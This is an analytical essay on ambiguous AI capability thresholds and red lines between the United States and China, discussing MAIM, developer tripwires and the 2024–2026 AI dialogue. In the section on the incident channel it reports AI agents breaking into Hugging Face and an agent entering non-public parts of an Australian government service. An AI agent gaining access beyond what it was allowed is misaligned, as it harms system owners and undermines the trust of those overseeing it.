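# Ambiguous AI Capability Thresholds Between States: Deterrence and Escalation

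## What is a capability threshold between states, and what can be ambiguous about it?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system or programme at which some consequence ought to follow. Between states, the consequence is usually a threatened one. One government tells another, or leaves it to guess, that it will respond to a certain degree of progress in AI with sanctions, sabotage or force. The idea draws on decades of argument over nuclear programmes, and today it applies mostly to the United States and China. The levels remain vague. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory found it unclear what states' red lines on AI are. People disagree about whether such vagueness keeps the rivalry stable or makes war more likely, partly because "vague" can mean several different things.

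Suppose Chinese intelligence officers report that an American company is using several thousand AI agents to design its next model. The agents write the code, run the experiments and choose which results to pursue, but a few dozen people still set the priorities and can stop the work. Beijing has already warned that it will not tolerate fully automated AI research, because a developer whose systems build their own successors might gain a permanent lead. One adviser says the company has crossed that line because people no longer do the research. Another disagrees because people still direct it, and adds that the same description, with fewer agents, fitted the company a year ago. The same ambiguity would arise if the two countries were reversed.

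The warning in this story is invented, but the red line is a real proposal. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks has named a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues much as the second adviser does that the speed-up AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly, so it is hard to justify a claim that any particular step went too far.

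### Deterrence, red lines and the two kinds of early attack

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making its expected harm to the actor exceed its expected gain. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how to prevent territorial aggression, builds on the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's definition of deterrence as "dissuasion by means of threat". The threat can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the act will fail. For example, Beijing might plan to corrupt the company's training runs so that the successor model never arrives. Deterrence by punishment persuades the other side that it will suffer too much even if the act succeeds, for instance through trade penalties that would hurt the American economy however good the new model was.

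Some classic theorists thought denial more persuasive than punishment because, as *What Deters and Why* explains, a rival can see troops and defences in place but has to guess at an intention to punish. That advantage probably shrinks in the AI case, because a state that reveals its means of sabotage gives the target a chance to fix the vulnerability.

A red line is a threshold or act that a state says or implies it will answer with force, sabotage or another penalty. A capability threshold need not be a red line, since two governments could agree that a certain level of automation triggers a telephone call or an inspection without threatening anything. Red lines also don't always deter in the strict sense. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, distinguish threats that uphold the status quo from compellent threats, which demand a change and usually come with a deadline. The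 difference matters when the capability in question keeps growing. If the American company has already automated its research by the time Beijing says "no fully automated AI research", Beijing is demanding that the company stop, rather than warning it not to start.

Whether a threat persuades anyone depends partly on resolve, a state's willingness to carry out the threat even if doing so hurts it too. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the economist Thomas Schelling's view that a deterrent threat must also come with an assurance that a state which complies will not suffer anyway. If Washington expects Beijing to sabotage American data centres whatever the company does, Washington gains nothing by holding the company back.

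When deterrence fails, or a government decides not to rely on it, the result may be a preventive or a preemptive attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. A Chinese strike on the data centres would be preventive if Beijing feared American power in two years' time, and preemptive if Beijing believed that a cyberattack on its nuclear command was hours away. In the reading of international law that Robinson and colleagues give, both kinds are illegal because a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Most of the worry about AI thresholds concerns preventive attacks. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an adversary may attack for this reason even if it is wrong about American AI, as long as it perceives the threat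 as severe enough.

### Lines around acts and lines around capabilities

A capability threshold marks what a state is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A stockpile of enriched uranium is a capability, and so is an AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Other red lines mark acts. In Taiwan, which MIRI uses as its model case of deterrence, the United States keeps its policy vague, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. Lines around the production of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons differ from lines around their use in the same way.

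Capability thresholds can be ambiguous partly because capability grows by degrees. A nuclear programme at least has recognisable steps. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) lists enriching uranium, constructing a weapon and conducting a test as places where a threatener could draw its line. AI development has fewer such steps, and a company can pass one without aiming at it, since a model trained to be better at programming in general will also be better at programming AI. Lonergan therefore doubts that states can deter the development of a very powerful AI at all. Trying to deter it assumes that "developed" and "not developed" are clearly separate conditions, and that the threatener can say in advance what the finished AI will look like. It also leaves room for salami tactics, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response.

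Civilian uses make thresholds more ambiguous. Robinson and colleagues note that nearly every nuclear activity has a possible civilian explanation, except late ones such as manufacturing plutonium metal. The problem is worse for chemical weapons. Most of the labour lies in producing the chemicals, industry needs many of the same ingredients, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make and hold most of them. No stage before use is a natural place to draw a line, which may be why governments have tended to draw it at use. AI looks closer to the chemical case than to the nuclear one, because most of the work that goes into a model that could attack a power grid also goes into one that helps engineers write software.

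A capability can also be hard to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so each side is likely to reach its own conclusion about the balance of power. Companies keep their models and training data secret for commercial reasons, apart from any military ones. Even developers may not know everything a model can do, because later training, or software that lets it use tools, can extend its abilities after the first tests.

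States could instead draw the line at use. Lonergan thinks that deterring particular military uses of AI in particular situations is the more feasible aim. The argument against waiting for use is that a capability might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others lastingly. The victim of its first use might then have no way to respond. MIRI similarly worries that the step from an accepted activity, such as automated software development, to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could be short. But the premise that a capability could confer such an advantage is shaky. Patell and Guest, who take the danger of preventive war seriously, say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding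 technical conditions to hold at once. The argument for capability lines is therefore strong only to the extent that one believes, or a frightened government believes, that a technology could make retaliation useless.

Thresholds based on acts are less ambiguous than thresholds based on capabilities, but they are still ambiguous. A government that would rather not respond can usually define "invasion" or "attack" in a way that excludes what happened.

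### Five things that can be unclear about a threshold

*Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, a Stanford thesis, divides a red line into a situational threshold, a demand, a threat and a justification. This is a good list of what the threatening state has to communicate. Even if it communicates all four well, it can remain unclear what the rival has done and whether the threatening state intends to carry out its threat. Any of the following can therefore be ambiguous between states.

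1. Where the line lies. President Barack Obama's line was "no Iranian nuclear weapon" and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability", and as Hymans and Gratias explain, the gap between them came down to whether enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is already as good as a bomb.
2. Whether the rival has crossed it. President Joe Biden warned Israel against a ground offensive in Rafah, in the south of Gaza, and after Israel moved in, the White House decided that this was not a "major ground operation", as DW's *Political 'red lines'* recounts.
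3. What response follows. Robert Malley, the American envoy for Iran, said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's programme advanced too far, a phrase that Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote and that covers anything from sanctions to bombing.
4. Whether the threatener will act. Obama had threatened to retaliate if Syria's government used chemical weapons, and after it did so in 2013 he described his own line as conditional on international cooperation and law.
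5. Whether the other side accepts the line at all. A government can point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits only the production of nuclear weapons, and claim a right to everything short of that.

A threshold can be clear in one of these respects and ambiguous in another. Suppose Beijing replaced its warning about automated research with an exact ceiling on the computing power that any one training run may use. Everyone would know where the line lay, but Beijing might still be unable to tell whether a run in Texas had exceeded it, and Washington might still reject Beijing's right to set it. If the company instead announced its crossing at a press conference, Beijing's officials would be certain it had happened, but nobody in Washington might know whether to expect a diplomatic note or a missile. Vagueness about the response could therefore steady the rivalry even if vagueness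 about whether a training run had crossed the line did not.

The Syrian case also shows that doubt about resolve can do harm even when the facts are clear. The attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed many people. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) judge that the American handling of the aftermath did unnecessary damage to relations with France and may have had profound consequences for deterrence more widely.

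All five differ from uncertainty about AI itself. Patell and Guest list three things America's adversaries may be unsure about: whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on the way to one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. Even a perfectly clear threshold would leave these questions open. They affect how strongly a state wants to enforce its own threshold or cross another state's.

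### Deliberate vagueness and vagueness that nobody chose

Sometimes a government knows where its red line is but is deliberately vague about its location or about what follows if a rival crosses it. This is called strategic ambiguity, and American policy on Taiwan is the standard example. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a similar approach to protecting American AI from foreign theft and sabotage. Washington would write a detailed and largely classified policy for its own agencies, and publish a short statement kept "deliberately less specific" to influence what adversaries expect.

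A threshold can also be ambiguous because no precise definition exists, even in private. Lonergan argues that a state cannot convey a clear threat against a future AI capability that it cannot itself describe. Iran's nuclear programme posed a similar problem, even though analysts could put numbers on it. They estimated Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get from permitted activity to the material for a bomb, but the estimates rested on a range of assumptions. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy therefore thought it unlikely that Tehran and Washington would share a definition of the tipping point, and saw a high risk of miscalculation. Stating their estimates openly would have helped only partly, since the two sides could still have meant different moments.

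A government that is withholding its threshold can look the same from outside as one that has not decided on it. In February 2012, when the Iranian crisis was coming to a head, *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler, 2012) described considerable speculation and debate about the Obama administration's red lines. Someone reading only the public statements could not have told how much of the uncertainty was deliberate. Governments have some reason to maintain this confusion, since withholding a decision sounds better than not having made one.

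The threatening state can clarify where its line lies and how it plans to respond, once it has decided these things itself. It can also say that it will act, but others may not believe it. The rival mostly controls whether others can tell if it has crossed the line, and only the rival can decide whether to accept the line. Strategic ambiguity in the usual sense, where a state is vague on purpose, therefore covers a fairly small part of the ambiguity around AI thresholds. In the story about the automated company, Beijing may have chosen the words "fully automated" because they were vague, but it did not choose to be unsure what the agents were doing.

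### Why the question arises with AI now

Private firms build the most capable AI systems, but threats between states are addressed to governments. A Chinese threat over automated research would have to reach the American company through Washington, which may not know exactly what the company has built and may not share its goals. Patell and Guest expect foreign observers to give little weight to this separation between company and state. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. The American government has also begun buying from AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received military awards with a ceiling of US$200 million.

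The United States and China lead the field, and many people in Washington describe their relationship as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly competent people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues, who quote the recommendation, add that China does not yet appear bent on racing beyond that level. If they are right, the two governments may not agree on which capabilities would call for a threshold.

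The pace of AI development is another difficulty. Generous and colleagues suggest that a gap of several months in AI capabilities could become a massive strategic advantage and lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. This is conjecture, since no state has yet gained such an advantage from AI. But a government that found it plausible would have very little time to establish what its rival had built, agree internally on whether it crossed the line, and give the rival a chance to stop.

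## Which AI thresholds have been proposed or agreed?

A few writers outside government have described levels of AI progress that states might answer with sabotage, and companies have set levels at which they promise to restrain themselves. Washington and Beijing have announced that they will discuss the risks of AI, warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, keep people involved in major military decisions, but they have not attached a threat to any of these commitments.

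### What MAIM is meant to deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first because the other could still destroy it.

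Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state falling behind in AI does better to disable the leader's project than to wait. A very powerful AI would endanger everyone if the leader lost control of it, and would put all other states under the leader's power if it kept control. They think disabling the project would be fairly easy, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default condition, which requires states to recognise their situation but does not require a treaty. They deny that they are urging anyone to attack.

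The paper is much less clear about what counts as a bid for dominance. In one passage, the feared outcome is a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could nullify the nuclear weapons of the others. In another, it is only a "large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which the paper predicts superpowers will refuse to accept. These could occur years apart, because a country can fall far behind in AI long before its rival is able to disarm it. What the paper calls subnuclear dominance falls between the two. An example is a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its missiles intact.

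They also write that a state can expect to lose its project if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Taken literally, this defines the threshold by what the rival believes. An American company could test its model thoroughly and still not know whether it had crossed the threshold, because that would depend on what officials in Beijing believed about the model.

The most specific threshold in the proposal is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. In its example, an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, it would compress a decade of AI development into a year, according to the paper. These numbers illustrate the danger but can't be used as a threshold. The paper gives no figure for how much human direction would keep a project permissible, or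 for how large a speed-up is too large.

The paper's conclusion anticipates an eventual slow recursion, supervised by several states and with an agreement to share the benefits. The target of deterrence is therefore a fast recursion by one state acting alone. A rival would have to judge the speed of the research and the quality of the supervision as well as the degree of automation.

An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three "critical capabilities" that deserve attention: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The paper uses these instead of "artificial general intelligence" because people use that term in too many ways for it to mark a clear threshold. It doesn't claim that each capability should trigger sabotage. Virology belongs mainly to the paper's separate plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, autonomous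 research belongs to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), its plan for deterrence between states, and cyberattack arguably belongs to both.

The same paper reports that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. If states had adopted expert-level virology as a red line, it would have been unclear from the first day whether developers had already crossed it. Either they had done so by March 2025, or doing well on a benchmark is different from having the capability, in which case someone still has to define the capability.

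### A ladder of attacks without a ladder of provocations

Hendrycks and colleagues are more definite about what a rival might do. They sketch an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity.

1. Espionage against the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), spoiling its training or making its chips fail more often.
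3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as a large attack on many data centres or threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the AI powers explain this escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It adds that deterrence will hold only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge.

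But the ladder ranks only the attacks and ties none of them to a level of AI progress. A company that had automated half of its research could learn from it that missiles come after cyberattacks, but not whether to expect espionage or a missile strike. Sabotage on the lower rungs may also go unnoticed, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. The paper presents this as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a company whose new model is disappointing may then not realise that a foreign state has enforced a red line against it, and sabotage mistaken for bad luck seems unlikely to deter the next attempt.

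The authors know that the thresholds are missing. They class the task "define escalation thresholds and signal intent" as a wicked problem, by which they mean an open-ended one with ambiguous requirements, and contrast it with preparing cyberattacks on data centres, which they consider tame. That seems right. As published, MAIM explains why states might enforce red lines around AI, and leaves it to the states to draw them. (Whether they would do better to leave the lines vague is a separate dispute.)

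### Thresholds that developers wrote for themselves

AI thresholds have also been proposed as triggers for developers' safety measures. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, discusses what it calls if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain safeguards if its model gains a certain capability, called a tripwire, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not in place. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar. Karnofsky notes that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, explored similar ideas in a statement from Beijing.

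When a model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer is supposed to guard it better or hold it back. The thresholds were not meant to deter states, but a government that wanted an AI red line and had no definition of its own might well use one, since they are the closest thing to a ready-made list.

The wording of the companies' thresholds is loose, at least in the versions that Karnofsky quotes. In 2024 Google's threshold for biological weapons was a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert". OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training in a relevant field. Anthropic's was whether access to the model would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, compared with a world of search engines and textbooks. The companies described most of the documents setting these thresholds as early or exploratory, so the phrases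 will probably change, but words like "significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantially" are hard to avoid when measuring a matter of degree.

Karnofsky thinks that loosely worded thresholds did little harm while models were weak. A model that can't answer questions about chemical weapons is below the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, those tests no longer show that a model is below the threshold, but they don't clearly show that the model has crossed it either. Serious disagreement then begins over what "significantly" means.

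His remedy is to attach to each tripwire a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that fails an easier prerequisite test probably lacks the capability. If a model passes the limit eval, it might still be harmless in the real world, but no better test remains, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

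This rule for handling doubt is sensible for a company deciding whether to add safeguards to its own product. Between rival states, the same rule would make doubt a reason for sabotage. A false alarm delays a company's product, but between states it could start a war, so a government that adopted a company's threshold would be unwise to adopt this rule with it.

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, all tentative. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and that carried, without difficult safeguards, a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. They are the ability to

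- guide a nonexpert in making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- help a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of those kinds;
- make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for the effect it achieves;
- dramatically improve the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
- dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
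- automate or dramatically accelerate AI research itself.

Three of these tripwires measure how much an AI helps a novice or a middling state. They are poor candidates for a red line between the United States and China, since neither country needs AI to reach the level of a moderately resourced programme. The tripwires for software flaws and AI research are better candidates, and they overlap with two of the three capabilities in the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*. There is therefore some agreement about which capabilities to worry about, but much less about the level at which each becomes unacceptable.

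Another drawback of borrowing a developer's thresholds is that the developer runs the tests, on models outsiders may never have seen, so a rival state has to take the results on trust. If Beijing said it would treat an American company's top level as a red line, the company would have a reason to define that level more loosely or announce less, which could make the threshold less effective as a safety measure.

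### The talks from Woodside to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have moved slowly. The Los Angeles Times reported before the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the two countries held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. President Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, and the leaders authorised further talks.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced technology to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their suspicion is understandable,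 because a limit on the most advanced AI would have come from the country that was also restricting China's supply of chips.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear weapons. This is the most precise AI limit the two countries have agreed on, but reports of it differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, the two leaders agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. An AI system that sifts radar data and alerts a general to incoming missiles would violate the first version but comply with the second, which is narrower.

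By May 2026 Washington had become more interested. The ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments, and officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's state visit to Beijing. A senior American official said that the channel's form was "yet to be determined". Alarm over this one model led to the discussions, without either side needing a formal threshold.

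### The incident channel and its missing triggers

In September 2026, China and the United States held a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations for the first time, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

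The United States and China published separate accounts of their agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes an AI dialogue and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House version, in which the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and the channel is for "SI incidents". The difference mostly reflects Trump's preferred wording, since his administration uses the term for AI in general. But Hendrycks and many others reserve "superintelligence" for systems vastly better than people at nearly everything, and a channel limited to such systems would cover very few incidents.

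Berkowitz immediately noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said that the dialogue would include ways of testing advanced models and that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify what counted as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

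Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, described different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notifying the other side when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

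Two recent cases show where these triggers differ and where both are unclear. In the first, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo's trigger would cover this, but Chan's might not unless the damage proved serious. In the second, another OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, though OpenAI said it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Neither trigger clearly covers this case, although Beijing might very much want to know about an American agent that gets into government systems.

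Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report incidents to it. Without such a rule, Washington could have no information to pass on, even if it had agreed on a definition.

Even with good triggers, the channel would not be a capability threshold, because states would use it only after an AI system had caused an incident. A company could build a model far better at hacking than any before it, keep it under tight control and never have an incident, so the channel would go unused while the balance of power changed. The channel could still prevent a war that begins with an accident, but it would do much less to prevent one that begins with one side's fear of what the other has built.

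### Shenzhen, and what rests on officials' remarks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control over military AI. He described the agreement in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first is much broader, because most military decisions are not major operations. For example, an air-defence system that picks its own targets might breach the first version without breaching the second.

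VOA reported that no written statement issued after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese accounts are more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, and asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

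Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but when only one side reports an oral understanding, the other may remember it differently. Trump's announcement the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI was even vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

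The presidents' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, dated that round to 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss the steps developers must complete before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to capability thresholds than incident alerts do, because someone would have to decide which systems need which steps.

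### How the thresholds compare

The table lists these lines roughly from the vaguest to the most precise about where the line lies, and grades each one on the five kinds of ambiguity. The grades are judgements based on the published wording.

| Threshold | Where the line lies | Whether a rival has crossed it | What response follows | Whether anyone will act | Whether the other side accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
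| Bid for AI dominance (MAIM) | Depends on the rival's beliefs | Very unclear | A range of attacks, not matched to levels | Unclear | Unclear |
| Serious AI incident (2026 channel) | Undefined | The developer may know first | An alert, then undefined | Unclear | Both accept the channel |
| Major military operation without a human (2026) | "Major" and "involved" undefined | Unclear | None stated | No threat made | Yes, by Bessent's account |
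| Fully autonomous AI research (MAIM) | Clear only at the extreme | Unclear from outside | The same range of attacks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Company levels (2024 wording) | Loose | Clearer to the developer than to a rival | Safeguards or delay | Depends on the company | Not written for states |
| Tripwires with limit evals | Fairly clear once someone writes the test | Clearer to the developer than to a rival | Safeguards or delay | Depends on the company | Not written for states |
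| Human decision on nuclear use (2024) | Fairly clear | Very hard to check | None stated | No threat made | Yes |

A precisely defined threshold can still be unclear in other ways. The nuclear commitment is the easiest to state, but an outsider would have great difficulty checking it because a human and a machine can send the same launch order. Limit evals would be far more useful to a developer than to a foreign intelligence service.

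States also seem to accept thresholds most readily when crossing them has no consequences. Sullivan's remark about traps suggests why. A Chinese official can endorse human control over AI without giving anything up, but endorsing a MAIM threshold would mean conceding that another state may wreck Chinese data centres once China's AI becomes too capable. An American official would have to make the same concession about American data centres. It would therefore be a mistake to read the agreements of 2024 and 2026 as early steps towards agreed red lines. They may be useful, but they leave out consequences for crossing a line, which are what make red lines difficult to agree.

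Neither Xinhua's account of the September agreement nor the White House version that Berkowitz reports names an AI capability that would lead either government to attack. Bessent's reported remarks of 20 November 2026 don't name one either. Either government could have made such a threat elsewhere or in private, but a company trying to stay clear of a Chinese or American red line could not find one in these announcements.

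## Which vital interests could a rival's AI threaten, and how does each side define them?

A state's threat to attack another country's AI is believable only if the state clearly cares about what that AI would endanger, because carrying out the threat would risk retaliation. If Beijing threatened to sabotage an American data centre, Washington would ask what Beijing would lose by doing nothing. Few people doubt that China would run great risks to keep its nuclear missiles usable, but it is much harder to believe that it would do the same to stop an American company from dominating the market for office software, even if a Chinese official had called that market vital.

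Interests also help a rival to guess where an unstated line lies. If a government cares above all that its missile submarines stay hidden, an AI that finds submarines is over the line and an AI that drafts contracts is not. If it cares about "technological leadership", almost any foreign advance hurts it a little, and no single advance obviously justifies force. The rival can then treat every advance as dangerous or treat none of them that way. It will probably do the latter, since the alternative is to give up AI. (Some states leave their vital interests undefined on purpose, as France does for its nuclear deterrent.)

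The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) criticizes earlier administrations for defining the "national interest" so broadly that almost nothing fell outside it. It then lists five "core, vital national interests". One is to keep a hostile power from dominating the Middle East and its oil. Another is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". Under that wording, a Chinese company would damage a vital American interest by persuading Indonesia's banks to adopt its AI models, though nobody expects a war over that. The wording may be a reasonable guide to trade policy, but it gives Beijing little idea of what the United States would fight for.

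### What Washington wants to protect

The same strategy also states a principle closer to the fear behind MAIM, that the United States cannot allow any nation to become so dominant that it could threaten American interests. But dominance could mean many things, and a Chinese developer cannot tell from the principle how large a lead in AI would be too large.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, is more detailed. It names three priority areas for battlefield dominance, with the goal of "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only a "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. The weaker wording may reflect how quickly AI changes, or it may mean nothing. A separate list on threats to the American homeland includes keeping nuclear forces able to survive an attack, protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks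 and countering biological weapons. These would make more believable red lines than technological leadership, because they concern harm to Americans rather than their country's rank against rivals.

Export controls serve both kinds of interest. According to the White House, they protect leading capabilities and influence where and how critical technologies develop. The second purpose goes well beyond keeping weapons from adversaries, and is the one Chinese officials are most likely to resent.

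Washington has also ordered something like a capability threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The consequence for developers is mild, as they may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

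This order shows a foreign government that Washington takes cyber capability seriously enough to measure it, but not what level Washington considers dangerous or what would happen if a Chinese model reached that level. Washington might fear an ability in a Chinese model that it would welcome in an American one.

Official vocabulary is ambiguous too. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the September 2026 order under which the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, which can include a program that sorts tax forms. If Washington later warned Beijing not to build super intelligence, no one could tell from the term alone which systems Washington meant.

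### What Beijing wants to protect

China's government uses the phrase "core interests" for matters on which it refuses to bargain. Its 2011 white paper on peaceful development lists sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity and reunification, the political system and social stability, and the basic safeguards for sustained economic and social development. Reunification with Taiwan is fairly specific, but development is so broad that an official could describe almost any restriction on chips as harming it. The Chinese list is therefore open to broad interpretation, much like the American one.

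*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that China's current five-year plan gives AI a central place and sets the goal of capturing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. As a statement of interests, this has the same weakness as the American line about standards. Two countries cannot both hold the commanding heights, but failing to hold them is far less serious than being conquered.

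Lonergan adds that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. China could therefore have a threshold that Americans would not notice. For example, an American company might release a model that is very good at helping people evade censorship and organise in secret. Officials in Washington might see a consumer product with no military use, while officials in Beijing might see a danger to the political system, which China lists among its core interests.

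China's stated worries about military AI are closer to American ones. In the 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that AI could deepen miscalculation and damage the strategic balance. After the September 2026 summit, its government again insisted on human control. These statements concern how states use AI and how a war might start by mistake. They do not specify how much AI progress China would tolerate in a rival.

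American observers disagree about how much China cares who reaches the most advanced AI first. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence is near and will change everything. In his account, they care more about putting AI into factories and robots. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this account. He says leaders of China's top laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some think they may never catch up.

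This disagreement matters for any red line. If Chinese leaders regard artificial general intelligence as an American obsession, they have little reason to risk a war over it. If they want it but cannot get it, they might see an American breakthrough as a permanent defeat.

### One side's interest as the other side's grievance

Washington sees controls on advanced chips as protecting a lead that keeps the United States safe. Beijing sees them, in the words of the Los Angeles Times, as "yet another U.S. effort to hold China back". This disagreement is the background to Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials treat proposed limits on a capability as a trap.

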